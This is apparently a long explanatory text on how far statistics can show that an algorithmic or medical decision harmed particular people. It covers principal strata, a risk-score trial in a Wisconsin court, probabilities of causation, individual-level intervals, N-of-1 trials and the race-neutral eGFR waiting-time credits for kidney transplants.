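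The textbook separates these explanations by looking at patients who would survive either way. If smaller breaths killed nobody who would have survived with traditional ones, these patients make up 65 percent of the total, and another 10 percent survive only with smaller breaths. The effect on unaided breathing among those who would survive either way is then between −17.6 and −1.9 points. Allowing for chance widens the range to between −26.7 and +3.9 points, so the trial doesn't settle whether smaller breaths slowed their recovery. A lender faces the same difficulty in measuring how a change in loan terms affected repayment, because only people who get loans can repay them, and the lender can't tell which borrowers it would have approved under both models.

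### Risk scores in a Wisconsin court

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) applied these methods to a human decision-maker in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. They ran a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. American courts use this set of risk scores when deciding whether to release people before trial. It rates an arrestee's risk of missing a court date and risk of committing a new crime, each from one to six, and gives a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. The scores depend on age and criminal history, and don't use race or gender.

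A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, court staff gave the judge the scores and a recommendation based on them. In the other cases, the judge decided without them. Imai and colleagues analyzed preliminary data from the trial's first year, with a year of follow-up, covering 1,891 people at their first arrest in the study.

The judge's decisions fell into three grades: release on a signed promise to return, bail of up to $1,000, and higher bail. The judge released about three quarters of arrestees on a promise in both groups, 705 of 943 without the scores and 705 of 948 with them. These totals don't show whether the scores were useful, because the judge might have become more lenient with people who posed no risk and stricter with people who did, leaving the totals unchanged.

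Imai and colleagues therefore grouped arrestees by the outcome each decision would produce, and measured how the scores changed the judge's decisions within each group. For missed court dates, they estimated that 67 percent of arrestees were *safe*, meaning they would appear whatever the judge decided. They put another 6 percent in a group that would appear only if the judge set at least a small bail, and 7 percent in a group that would appear only if the bail was high. The remaining 20 percent, whom they called *risky*, would miss a date under any of the three decisions.

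These groups can't be observed directly, so the estimates need several assumptions. The scores must affect arrestees only through the judge's decision, which is plausible because an arrestee might not even know whether the judge had seen the scores. A stricter decision must also never make misconduct more likely. The researchers acknowledge that this could fail if paying bail puts someone under financial strain. With only these assumptions and the random assignment, they can determine the direction of the scores' effect on decisions about each group, but only a range for its size. For instance, suppose the judge can only release or detain people. If more new crimes occurred when the judge saw the scores, that would mean the judge had released more people whom detention would have stopped from committing one.

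To get exact estimates, Imai and colleagues also assumed that the recorded data included everything relevant that the judge knew. This is the weakest assumption, because the judge had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the arrestee's job and family. The researchers tested how much such unrecorded information might matter by allowing the judge's decision and the arrestee's risk to have a correlation of up to 0.3 that the data didn't explain. Most results changed little, although those for women became very uncertain.

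The scores had little overall effect on decisions in any of the groups for missed court dates or new crimes, but the effects may have differed by gender. With the scores, the judge seemed more lenient toward women at every level of risk, which suggests that the scores didn't help the judge distinguish safe women from risky ones. For violent crime, the judge seemed stricter toward men in the groups that posed a risk and treated safe men about the same as without the scores, which is closer to what the scores are meant to achieve. But the evidence for these patterns is weak, because only 400 of the arrestees were women and only 109 of all the arrestees committed a new violent crime.

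The trial compared showing the judge a score with showing none. An operator could use the same design to compare two versions of a score by randomly choosing which one the judge sees. It could then estimate whether an update led to harsher treatment of people who would have caused no trouble, but it could not identify those people.

### Fair treatment within hidden groups

The same groups can be used to define fairness. In *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang (2020) propose that people whom a decision would affect in the same way should have the same chance of each decision, whatever their race, gender or other protected characteristic. In their example, a judge must detain or release each person in two invented groups of 500 arrestees.

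| The arrestee would commit a new crime | Detained in group A | Detained in group B | Detention rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether detained or released | 120 of 150 | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Only if released | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 | 50% |
| Only if detained | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| In neither case | 30 of 150 | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| All arrestees | 250 of 500 | 220 of 500 | A: 50%, B: 44% |

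The judge satisfies *principal fairness* because the rates match in every row above the total. Common tests based on court records would still show a disparity. Of the people who go on to commit a new crime, the judge had detained 60 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B. The gap arises because group A has more people who would commit a crime even if detained, and the judge is especially likely to detain them.

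In practice nobody has this table, and estimating it requires assumptions that the example violates. Imai and Jiang's method for checking principal fairness assumes that detention never causes a crime, but 100 of the 1,000 invented arrestees would offend only if detained. An analyst who made that assumption would count everyone who wouldn't offend after release as safe. Even if she knew exactly how many people in each group would offend under each decision, she would estimate that the judge detained 29 percent of safe arrestees in group A and 25 percent in group B. The true figure is 20 percent in both.

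Among other things, principal fairness would require the invented lender to refuse the same share of women as men among applicants who would avoid hardship only with a loan. The lender could estimate whether the new model had widened a gap between the two refusal rates. But if twice as many women as men depend on a loan in this way, refusing a tenth of each group still harms twice as many women. Imai and Jiang stress that their criterion applies to groups and can't be defined for one individual, so a refused applicant couldn't use it to show that the lender had treated her unfairly.

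### The objection that nobody can find the groups

Dawid and Didelez think researchers imagine a characteristic that determines how each person would respond, then calculate as though it existed. They liken this to the old joke their paper is named after, in which a mathematician on a desert island has tinned tuna but nothing to open it with, and solves the problem by imagining a can opener.

Their argument applies to the loan officers. If each officer follows a consistent policy, a complete enough record of the policy and the applicant would determine both decisions, and the 280 would be particular people. But an officer's decision may depend partly on mood or on how the previous interview went. Perhaps each of the 400 had a 90 percent chance of approval with the old recommendation and a 20 percent chance with the new one. The approval rates would then be the same as under consistent policies,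 but there would be no fixed group of 280.

*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* makes the related objection that an effect in an unknown part of the population may not be clearly useful for decisions, especially if that part is small or doesn't exist. Estimating the effect can also depend on assumptions that no real experiment could disprove.

Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, objects instead to researchers replacing their original question with one about a stratum because the method can handle the new one. He doesn't object to sorting people by how they would respond, or to studying a hidden group when it is what the researcher cares about. His example is the direct effect of a grandfather's income on a child's education, apart from its effect through the father's education. Using principal strata, a researcher could define this effect only in families where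 the grandfather's income made no difference to the father's education.

The lender could make the same mistake if its new model also changed interest rates. *Multiply robust estimation of causal effects under principal ignorability* (2020) notes that effects among people whose intermediate variable doesn't change can measure a treatment's direct effect. Comparing the 5,600 under the two models would show how the new rates affected borrowers approved by both, but not how those rates would have affected the 400, whom the new model refused. To learn whether to approve them at the new rates, the lender would need an experiment that offered them such loans.

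Defenders reply that a hidden group can still be the right one to study. In *Commentary on "Principal stratification"*, Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011) argue that some of these effects are of scientific interest in vaccine trials. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a vaccine makes an infection milder in people who would catch it with or without the vaccine. Comparing all the vaccinated and unvaccinated people who get infected wouldn't answer this, because the vaccine also changes who gets infected. Zeng (2026) explains in *Interpreting the Estimand Framework From a Causal Inference Perspective* that international guidance for drug developers, published in 2019, includes the principal stratum approach among five strategies for handling events during a trial that make a treatment's effect harder to measure.

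The reply is persuasive when the question is about a tool's overall performance. A court deciding whether to keep a risk score has good reason to ask whether the score leads judges to set bail for people who would have returned to court anyway, even if no one can identify those people. The answer depends on the assumptions used to estimate it, so the court should also check how much the estimate changes when those assumptions are relaxed.

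The lender doesn't need the hidden group's figure to decide whether to show its officers the old recommendation again. It can use the 7-point average gain for all 400 applicants, which the experiment measured directly. The 10-point figure for the hidden 280 matters more if the lender plans to replace the officers with software, because the choice of model would then determine whether each of the 400 got a loan. But applying that figure to all 400 assumes that loans would help the other 120 just as much. The officers made the same decision about each of those 120 whichever recommendation they saw, perhaps because they had information that the models lacked.

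## What can be established about one named person

Suppose the lender's new model refuses an applicant who has no savings, and within a year her landlord evicts her. She sues, and rerunning her application through the old model shows that it would have approved her. She still has to show that the loan would have let her keep her home. The usual civil standard is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50 percent.

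The best evidence is what happened to people like her. If the lender refuses all 200 applicants without savings whose decisions flipped against them, 150 suffer hardship, and the refusal causes that hardship for 50 to 100 of them. If nothing distinguishes her from the rest of the 150, the probability that the refusal caused her hardship is between one third and two thirds. She has the burden of proof, so she would probably lose, although the lender hasn't shown that the refusal was harmless.

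Even less can be established about an applicant with savings. The refusal may have caused all 10 cases of hardship in her group or none, so the probability that it caused hers could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

### The probability of necessity

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2000) call this quantity the *probability of necessity*. For the applicant, it is the chance that she would have avoided hardship if she had received the loan, given that the lender refused her and she suffered hardship.

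Let a be the share of applicants who suffer hardship when refused, and b the share who suffer it when approved. A randomized holdout measures both, and the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds then put the share harmed by refusal between max(0, a − b) and min(a, 1 − b). Everyone harmed is among those who suffer when refused, so dividing by a gives the probability for someone who was refused and suffered:

max(0, a − b) ÷ a ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(a, 1 − b) ÷ a.

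For applicants without savings, a is 0.75 and b is 0.50, which gives 0.25 ÷ 0.75 and 0.50 ÷ 0.75.

When refusal makes hardship more common, the lower limit is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the *relative risk*, a ÷ b. This limit exceeds 50 percent when the relative risk exceeds 2. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a relative risk above 2 as the test of responsibility, which they call a conservative reading of the civil standard. Meeting the test shows that causation is more likely than not, but a claimant who falls short may still have been harmed.

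The test is especially hard to meet for people who were already at high risk. Half of the applicants without savings suffer hardship even with a loan, so even if every refusal ended in hardship, the relative risk in their group could not exceed 2, and no one in the group could win on these figures.

Recorded features can narrow the range, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. If the lender ignored savings, the range for a refused applicant in hardship would be 25 to 100 percent. Using the holdout results for each savings group would narrow it to 31 to 69 percent, even if the lender didn't know whether this applicant had savings.

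### Evidence from people's own choices

A randomized trial assigns treatment regardless of what people would have chosen. Those choices can be informative, because people often know things about their situation that no researcher has recorded. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) use an invented drug for a deadly disease to show how much these choices can add. In their example, a trial finds the same survival rates for men and women. A survey then records what happens when patients choose whether to take the drug.

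| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Survive when the trial gives them the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Survive when the trial withholds it | 21% | 21% |
| Choose the drug outside the trial | 70% | 70% |
| Survive, among those who choose it | 70% | 27% |
| Survive, among those who avoid it | 70% | 70% |
| **Would survive only with the drug** | **49%** | **28%** |
| **Would survive only without the drug** | **21%** | **0%** |

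The last two rows follow from the others. Of every 100 men, 30 avoid the drug, and 21 of those survive. According to the trial, only 21 men in 100 would survive without the drug. The surviving avoiders make up all 21, so none of the 70 men who choose the drug would survive without it. The drug therefore saves the 49 choosers who survive. The trial also found that 49 men in 100 survive with the drug. The surviving choosers make up all 49, so none of the avoiders would survive with the drug, and it would kill the 21 who survive without it.

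Among 100 women, 70 choose the drug and 19 of them survive. The trial found that 49 would survive if all 100 took it, so the other 30 survivors must be the 30 women who avoid it. The drug therefore saves the 19 choosers who survive, would save the 9 avoiders who die without it, and harms no one.

These figures establish what the drug did in individual cases. If a man chose the drug and recovered, it saved him, even though nobody saw what would have happened without it.

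Tian and Pearl had earlier applied the same reasoning to an invented lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who had chosen to take a painkiller. In a trial, 1.6 percent of patients died with the drug and 1.4 percent without it. From the trial alone, the probability that the drug killed him could be as low as 12.5 percent. Outside the trial, half of patients took the drug, and 2.8 percent of those who didn't take it died. Those deaths amount to 1.4 percent of all patients, which matches the trial's death rate without the drug, so they account for everyone who would die without it. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the probability that it killed Mr. A is 100 percent.

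This certainty depends heavily on the exact figures. If the trial's death rate without the drug had been 1.45 percent instead of 1.4, the lower limit would have fallen from 100 percent to 50. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, point out that the range in the men's case shrinks to a single number only because men who want the drug always die without it and men who don't want it always die with it. With different survey figures, they find that the drug harms between 0 and 12 percent of patients. The trial alone would give 0 to 21 percent, so the survey still narrows the range, but it no longer shows whether any particular patient would be harmed.

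The method also needs two assumptions: *consistency*, meaning that a treatment has the same result whether a person chooses it or a researcher assigns it, and that the trial and the survey cover the same kind of people. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on consistency, because taking part in a study creates fears and expectations, and that trials recruit unusual patients. Dawid and Senn find the second assumption highly implausible. They cite an arthritis study whose two parts followed nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two parts differed in important ways at the outset, and those who took lumiracoxib had different outcomes in each part. Sarvet and Stensrud make explicit that applying the results to later cases also requires assuming that nothing relevant has changed since.

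Dawid and Senn also object to using these figures to choose treatments. A doctor who withheld the drug from men to avoid killing 21 percent of them would lower their survival rate from 49 to 21 percent. That is a strong argument against the practice, but it doesn't affect a claim about a past injury, where nobody is choosing a treatment.

Loan applicants don't choose whether the lender approves them, but a loan officer's choice can serve the same purpose. Suppose officers had decided for themselves whether to approve 200 similar applicants who had no savings, and that they refused 100, of whom 80 suffered hardship.

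- If 70 of the 100 they approved avoided hardship, the officers were good at picking people whom a loan would suit. The holdout implies that 100 of the 200 would do well with a loan, which leaves 30 among those they refused. The refusals therefore caused at most 30 of the 80 cases of hardship and at least 10, so the probability for a refused applicant in hardship is 12.5 to 37.5 percent, and her claim fails.
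- If only 30 of the 100 avoided hardship, the officers were picking the wrong people. Then 70 of those they refused would have done well with a loan, the probability is 62.5 to 87.5 percent, and she has met the civil standard.

This works only if the decision-maker knew something that isn't in the file. When software alone decides, the decision depends entirely on recorded data, so it adds no information about the applicant. Automation makes it easy to show that a decision changed, but it removes this source of evidence about whether the change caused harm. The lender might still narrow the range if it understood part of how a refusal leads to hardship. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of this kind can help.

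### When chance decides part of the outcome

The calculations so far assume that what would have happened to the applicant with the loan is settled, though nobody can observe it. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) drops that assumption. In its models, someone who knew every cause of an outcome might still be unable to predict it. An applicant would have one chance of hardship if refused and another if approved. What actually happened to her stays fixed, while what would have happened under the other decision is a separate random draw.

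Watson and Beckers prove that any range calculated without further assumptions is the same whether or not outcomes are partly chance, so the applicant's probability is still between one third and two thirds. But their approach allows milder assumptions. Ordinary monotonicity is the assumption that refusal never spares anyone hardship. *Stochastic monotonicity* requires only that refusal never lowers anyone's chance of hardship, so refusal could still spare someone who would have been unlucky with the loan. Another assumption, the *margin condition*, is that nobody's outcome is certain, for example that everyone's chance of hardship is between 10 and 90 percent under either decision.

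| Assumption about applicants without savings | Probability that refusal caused a refused applicant's hardship |
|---|---|
| None | 33–67% |
| Refusal never spares anyone hardship | 33% |
| The two outcomes are not negatively correlated | 33–50% |
| Refusal never lowers anyone's chance of hardship | 33–56% |
| Everyone's chance is between 10% and 90% under either decision | 42–58% |
| Everyone has the same chances, and the rest is luck | 50% |

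No row has a range entirely above 50 percent. The applicant can't win under any of these assumptions, though the lender could win under some of them.

Milder assumptions can still settle other decisions. Watson and Beckers consider a doctor who will give a drug only if it saves more than three times as many patients as it kills. In their version of the drug example, the doctor would refuse if the share killed reached 14 percent. The trial and survey together put that share at up to 16 percent, so the doctor can't be sure the drug qualifies. Adding the assumption of stochastic monotonicity lowers the maximum to 11.5 percent, so the doctor would give the drug.

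Chance also changes what it means to say that the refusal harmed someone. In the table's last row, every applicant has a 75 percent chance of hardship if refused and a 50 percent chance if approved. An applicant who was refused and suffered hardship would have had a 50 percent chance of avoiding it with the loan, so her probability of necessity is 50 percent. It would still be 50 percent if refused applicants had only a 50 percent chance of hardship, even though the refusal would then have made no difference to her odds. She would count as possibly harmed only because she might have had better luck with the loan.

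Watson and Beckers accept this consequence. In their models, a person is harmed if she did badly and would have done well under the alternative. She need not be a type of person whom the decision was bound to hurt, and almost any decision has some chance of harming someone, even one that improves everyone's odds. They suggest using the level of harm that an ineffective treatment would produce as a reference point when deciding how heavily to weigh harm. For a refused applicant, it seems more sensible to ask how much the refusal raised her chance of hardship (25 points in this example). That increase describes what the lender did to her, whereas the probability of necessity also includes luck that the lender had no part in.

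### A range for each person

Some statistical methods do produce results about individuals, but those results are easy to overinterpret. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, construct a range for the effect on each person. The method suits outcomes measured in numbers, such as an applicant's bank balance after a year. If the lender refused an applicant, it knows the balance after refusal and has to predict only what the balance would have been with the loan. It can do this in four steps.

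1. It takes the applicants in the holdout who got the loan and splits them into two sets.
2. It uses one set to build a model that predicts a likely range for the balance from an applicant's file.
3. It checks the predictions on the other set and widens or narrows all the ranges by the same amount, until they contain about 90 percent of the actual balances.
4. It applies the adjusted model to the refused applicant and compares the result with her actual balance.

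Suppose she has $300, and the range for her balance with the loan is $500 to $2,400. The refusal then appears to have cost her between $200 and $2,100. In a randomized trial, the 90 percent guarantee holds for any sample size and even with a poor prediction model, but a poor model gives wide ranges.

But the guarantee is an average over people. If 80 percent of applicants have salaries and the rest are self-employed, the method can be right for 98 percent of the first group and only 58 percent of the second and still reach 90 percent overall. Lei and Candès note that no method can guarantee useful ranges at 90 percent for every kind of person without assumptions about the data. *Chiseling* (2025) adds that the 90 percent is also an average over possible sets of data, so the success rate with the lender's one holdout may be lower.

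A lender or a court would be most interested in the applicants whose range excludes zero, but the guarantee doesn't apply to that group on its own. If the refusals changed nobody's balance, about 40 of 400 ranges would still exclude zero, and all of them would be wrong. The method is also of little use for a yes-or-no outcome such as hardship. An applicant without savings has an even chance of hardship with the loan, so a 90 percent range has to include both hardship and no hardship.

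Ranges are harder to justify for someone whose outcome is unknown under both models, such as a person who is about to apply. Lei and Candès offer a shortcut for this case but say it has no formal guarantee. In *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026) construct an example in which the shortcut covers 75.5 percent of people instead of 90, however much data there is. They also prove that, with data from outside a trial, a method that guarantees coverage for every possible population must produce ranges that are infinitely wide on average, even if the recorded features capture everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. A randomized trial avoids this problem for the people in it because the researchers know each person's chance of getting each treatment.

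### A list with a limited share of mistakes

*Interactive identification of individuals with positive treatment effect while controlling false discoveries* (Duan, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2021) goes further and gives a method that produces a list of names. The lender sets the largest share of false entries it will accept, say 20 percent, and the method keeps the expected share within that limit. The method requires that the lender decided who got the loan by flipping a fair coin, and that one applicant's result didn't affect another's.

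An analyst sees everyone's file and outcome but not who got the loan. She removes people whom the loan probably didn't affect. After each removal, the computer reveals whether that person got the loan, which helps her choose the next one. Meanwhile, it checks how the remaining people's outcomes compare with what their files predicted. An approved applicant who did better than predicted counts as a plus, and so does a refused applicant who did worse. The opposite results count as minuses. If the loan made no difference to someone, the coin alone decided whether they are a plus or a minus. The number of minuses therefore shows roughly how many of the pluses could be there by chance:

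estimated share of false entries = (minuses + 1) ÷ pluses.

Once this falls to 20 percent, the computer lists the pluses.

Suppose a holdout includes 200 applicants without savings, half of them refused, and the analyst keeps only those who suffered hardship. This leaves 75 refused applicants, the pluses, and 50 approved ones, the minuses. The estimate is 51 ÷ 75, or 68 percent, so the lender can name nobody. This fits the earlier finding that the refusal may have caused only a third of these cases. To lower the estimate to 20 percent, the analyst would need a group in which refusal made hardship about five times as common. People who needed a van repaired to keep their jobs might be such a group. If it included 50 refused applicants in hardship and 9 approved ones, the estimate would be 10 ÷ 50, and the lender could name all 50 refused applicants.

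Even then, an applicant on the list couldn't claim an 80 percent chance of having been harmed. The 20 percent is an average over all possible outcomes of the coin flips, and some entries may be much more doubtful than others.

The definition of a false entry also matters, and the method works with several. Under one, an entry is false if the person's own outcome would have been the same with or without the loan. Under another, it is false if the loan makes no difference to the odds for people with the same file. Under the second definition, a list of all 200 applicants without savings would contain no false entries, because refusal makes hardship more likely for people like them, even though refusal would harm at most half of them. Anyone who receives such a list should ask which definition produced it. The basic method also doesn't count an entry as false if the loan would have hurt that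 person, but an extension by Duan and colleagues does.

### A minimum number without names

Other methods count affected people without identifying any of them. *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects* (Chen and Li, 2024) improves on an earlier method of this kind and illustrates it with an education experiment on 233 people, 164 of whom received the treatment. The earlier method showed, with 90 percent confidence, that the treatment had benefited at least 88 of them.

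It reached that number by testing whether fewer beneficiaries could explain the results. Suppose that only 87 people benefited. This would fit the results best if all 87 were in the treated group and had its highest scores. The method moves those 87 to the bottom of the ranking and checks whether the rest of the treated group still did better than chance would explain. If they did, 87 is too few. The same test can set limits on quantiles of the individual effects, such as the median effect.

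Chen and Li point out that this explanation is needlessly extreme, because a random draw is very unlikely to put everyone who benefited into the treated group. The earlier result also means that at least 88 of the 164 treated people (about 54 percent) benefited. Since the untreated group was similar, about half of all 233 people would probably benefit. Chen and Li use this reasoning to improve the methods and draw stronger conclusions from the same data.

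Unlike the prediction ranges, this result doesn't depend on treating the participants as a random sample from a larger population. The lender could use the method to show, for instance, that refusal left at least 60 of the people in its holdout with less money. That would refute a claim that the change hurt nobody, but it wouldn't help any particular applicant show that she was one of them.

### Switching one person back and forth

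Researchers can sometimes measure a change's effect on one person directly by giving that person both versions in turn. Doctors do this in *N-of-1 trials*, in which a single patient alternates between treatments, ideally in random order and without knowing which is which. Doctors have long had patients try one drug and then another informally, but the results are unreliable because symptoms come and go and patients may want to please the doctor.

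Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, set out when such a trial works. In the simplest case, the outcome on a given day depends only on that day's treatment, lasting facts about the person, and passing influences that affect that day alone, so earlier treatments and outcomes don't affect it. The difference between the person's average results on the two treatments is then an unbiased estimate of the average effect on that person. They also show how to allow for trends and lingering effects under further assumptions.

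Lingering effects are common. *Instrumental Variable Approach to Estimating Individual Causal Effects in N-of-1 Trials* (2023) analyzes a trial of whether alcohol triggers episodes of AF, an irregular heartbeat. The researchers allowed for an effect on the following day but no later, because the body usually eliminates alcohol within 12 hours. Without some such limit, any earlier drink could have caused an episode.

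Some uses of AI come close to meeting these conditions. For example, a woman who dictates her emails may suspect that an update has made the software worse at understanding her accent. The operator could assign her the old or the new version at random each morning for 40 days, without telling her which. If she averages 6 corrections per hundred words with the new version and 4.5 with the old, and her daily figures typically vary by about 2, the difference of 1.5 has a margin of error of about 1.2. The update has then probably made the software worse for her, whatever it did for other people. Spam filters, live captions and route suggestions could also be tested this way, provided the operator has kept the old version running and neither version learns from the user during the test.

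The result is still an average over her days. It can show that the update slows her down overall, but not that the old version would have interpreted the one message that lost her a client correctly. Getting a clear answer may also take many days. Dawid and Senn describe a drug study in which each subject took both formulations more than once. The average over all subjects still predicted a person's response better than that person's own results did.

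A coding assistant is a harder case, because a mistake one version makes on Monday is still in the program on Tuesday, when the other version has to work with it. Giving each version its own self-contained tasks would reduce the problem. If an assistant remembers earlier conversations, one version's answers carry over into the other's sessions unless the operator keeps a separate memory for each. A tutoring program is meant to have a lasting effect, and a student can't unlearn what the first version taught her before she uses the second.

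Decisions about loans, jobs and prison sentences don't meet the conditions at all. A lender that rejects an applicant could approve her next year, but by then she may have an eviction on her record. An employer can't hire and reject the same candidate in alternate weeks, and a judge can't give back the months a defendant has spent in prison to see how he would have lived outside.

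## Scarce places: who was held back and who was displaced

Transplant hospitals in the United States have identified more than 21,000 people whom a medical formula had put at a disadvantage, and have credited them with the time they lost on the kidney waiting list. They could do this because the formula was simple, the cutoff was fixed and many old blood tests had survived. It is much harder to say who missed a kidney because of the formula, or who waited longer because of the correction, since each kidney can go to only one patient.

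### How the formula delayed patients

Doctors estimate how well a person's kidneys work from the level of creatinine, a waste product that kidneys filter out of the blood. A lower *estimated glomerular filtration rate*, or eGFR, means worse kidney function. From 1999 the standard equations also included race. One multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.210, and a later one multiplied it by 1.159, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*. The justification was that Black people have more muscle on average, which Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call a misconception.

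An adult on the waiting list gains waiting time from when their eGFR is 20 or less, or from the day they began dialysis if that is earlier (Howell, 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*). Waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney from a deceased donor, as the transplant researcher Jesse Schold explains in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026).

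Suppose a Black patient's eGFR is 18 before the race adjustment. The later equation gives her

18 × 1.159 = 20.9.

Her result is about 21, so she misses the cutoff. A white patient with the same age, sex and creatinine gets 18 and qualifies. The Black patient's adjusted result won't reach 20 until her unadjusted result has fallen to 20 ÷ 1.159, or 17.3. If her unadjusted result drops two points a year, the fall from 20 to 17.3 takes about 16 months, during which she gains no waiting time. If it drops one point a year, the fall takes nearly three years.

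In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. The patients reached the cutoff sooner when the race coefficient was left out. However, the usual estimates corresponded poorly to directly measured kidney function, so recalculating a result shows what a different formula would have given, but not necessarily how well the patient's kidneys were working.

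### Searching the old records

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national transplant rules, banned race-based equations from July 2022. It then ordered every kidney program to look back through its waiting list. Programs had from 5 January 2023 to 3 January 2024 to complete the work, according to the *Implementation notice* (2023) from UNOS, the nonprofit that ran the network.

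1. The program wrote to all its kidney candidates, whatever their race, to explain the review.
2. It searched the records of candidates registered as Black for an old result that was above 20 with the race coefficient and 20 or less without it.
3. It applied to OPTN to start the candidate's waiting time from the date of that result.
4. It wrote to every candidate again to say whether they qualified.

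This was a form of replay, done largely by hand. Many laboratory reports had printed one result for Black patients and another for everyone else, but WHYY reported that staff often worked evenings and weekends to find those reports. The hospitals had to search for them, and patients did not have to prove they would have received a kidney sooner.

Staff could still reach different answers about a patient near the cutoff. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, note that programs may use any equation without a race variable, and different equations can give slightly different results.

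The look-back also generously assumes that if a patient's old blood test had shown 18 instead of 21, her doctor would have referred her and a hospital would have registered her that same day. The correction can therefore start her waiting time on the date of that test, although a candidate who isn't on dialysis ordinarily gains no time before she joins the list. A patient of another race whose doctor was slow to refer her gets no such credit. But the alternative was to work out what thousands of doctors would have done years earlier, which can't be determined from the records.

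### What happened after the correction

A study led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026, compared transplant rates before and after the policy began. It used data from January 2022 to June 2025 on 181,314 adults on the active waiting list, of whom 56,344 were Black. HCPLive reports that 21,119 candidates received credit totaling 51,061 years. The median credit was 1.7 years, half of the credits were between 0.9 and 3.0 years, and the largest was 21.2 years.

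The researchers used an *interrupted time series*, which estimates the trend before a change and checks whether the rate jumps when the change takes effect. Among Black candidates, the transplant rate jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95 percent confidence interval, 3.5 to 7.0). It then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month, as it did among other candidates.

The credits weren't assigned at random, so something else that happened in early 2023 might explain part of the jump. Two findings make this less likely. Lyden and colleagues found that the rate of transplants from deceased donors rose for Black candidates but not for other candidates with similar characteristics and waiting times. Transplants from living donors, who usually choose the recipient, didn't change significantly in either group. The researchers saw no apparent difference between the groups in how waiting-list deaths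 changed.

By June 2025, 7,484 of the credited patients had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Some of them would have received one by then without the credit, so the credits caused fewer than 7,484 transplants. The hospitals can name every credited patient but can't tell which of these transplants happened because of the credit.

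### Whom the look-back missed

Obayemi and colleagues followed the process at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where the national system had identified 274 Black candidates for review. The hospital obtained credit for 109 of them and found no qualifying laboratory result for 104. Of the rest, 26 had left the list, 26 had already had a transplant and 9 had died.

Not all of the 104 were held back by the formula. Some patients learn that they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail and they need emergency dialysis, so the formula had no chance to delay them. Others may have had a qualifying blood test at a clinic whose records the hospital couldn't see. The formula therefore held back at least 109 of the 274 candidates, and the data don't show how many more.

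Published figures for the share of Black candidates who received credit vary widely, partly because they count different things.

| Group | Share credited |
|---|---|
| Black candidates in the national study (21,119 of 56,344) | 37% |
| Listings of Black candidates in the first year | 32% |
| Black candidates Northwestern had to review (109 of 274) | 40% |
| The same candidates, without those who had died, left or had a transplant (109 of 213) | 51% |
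| Two other hospitals | 26% and 54% |

The 32 percent comes from Schold's research and counts listings, so a patient listed at two hospitals counts twice. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Khazanchi was surprised that fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit. That doesn't match the 37 percent from his study's totals, so he was probably using a different denominator. Every denominator includes people whom the formula never delayed, so none of these figures is the share of held-back patients whom the look-back found.

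Schold and Khazanchi both suggest that some hospitals were better at finding old results. Schold adds that people with better access to health care have more tests on record. A patient who rarely saw a doctor was therefore less likely to get credit, even if the formula had delayed her just as long.

The look-back covered only people on a waiting list, so it did not help those who had died before it began or those whose doctors never referred them because the formula made their kidneys look healthier than they were. Hospitals have no list of these people. Programs must still check newly listed candidates, and OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) updated that requirement, effective September 2025.

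One patient, Cleveland Holt, sued. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that a hospital told him he should have been on the kidney waiting list in 2016 instead of 2019. The records can establish the three-year delay. To show that he would have received a kidney by a particular date, he would also need to know who else would have been ahead of him.

### Who waited longer

OPTN (2024) told patients in a leaflet, "Your waiting time will not decrease for any reason." But a candidate's place in line also depends on other candidates' waiting time. A candidate with four years of waiting time keeps all four but falls behind someone whose credit raises their total from three years to five.

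The study found no significant change in the transplant rate among candidates of other races. News reports give the estimate as a rise of 0.6 transplants per 1,000 listings, but the confidence interval runs from −1.8 to 0.7, so the estimate was almost certainly a fall of 0.6. L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who wasn't involved in the study, wrote in a commentary that the findings suggest the policy "did not harm individuals of other races."

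The evidence doesn't rule out that other candidates lost transplants as Black candidates gained them. There were about 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate, so a fall of 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings among the others would have offset the whole gain. The interval excludes a fall that large but allows one of 1.8, which would have offset three quarters of the gain.

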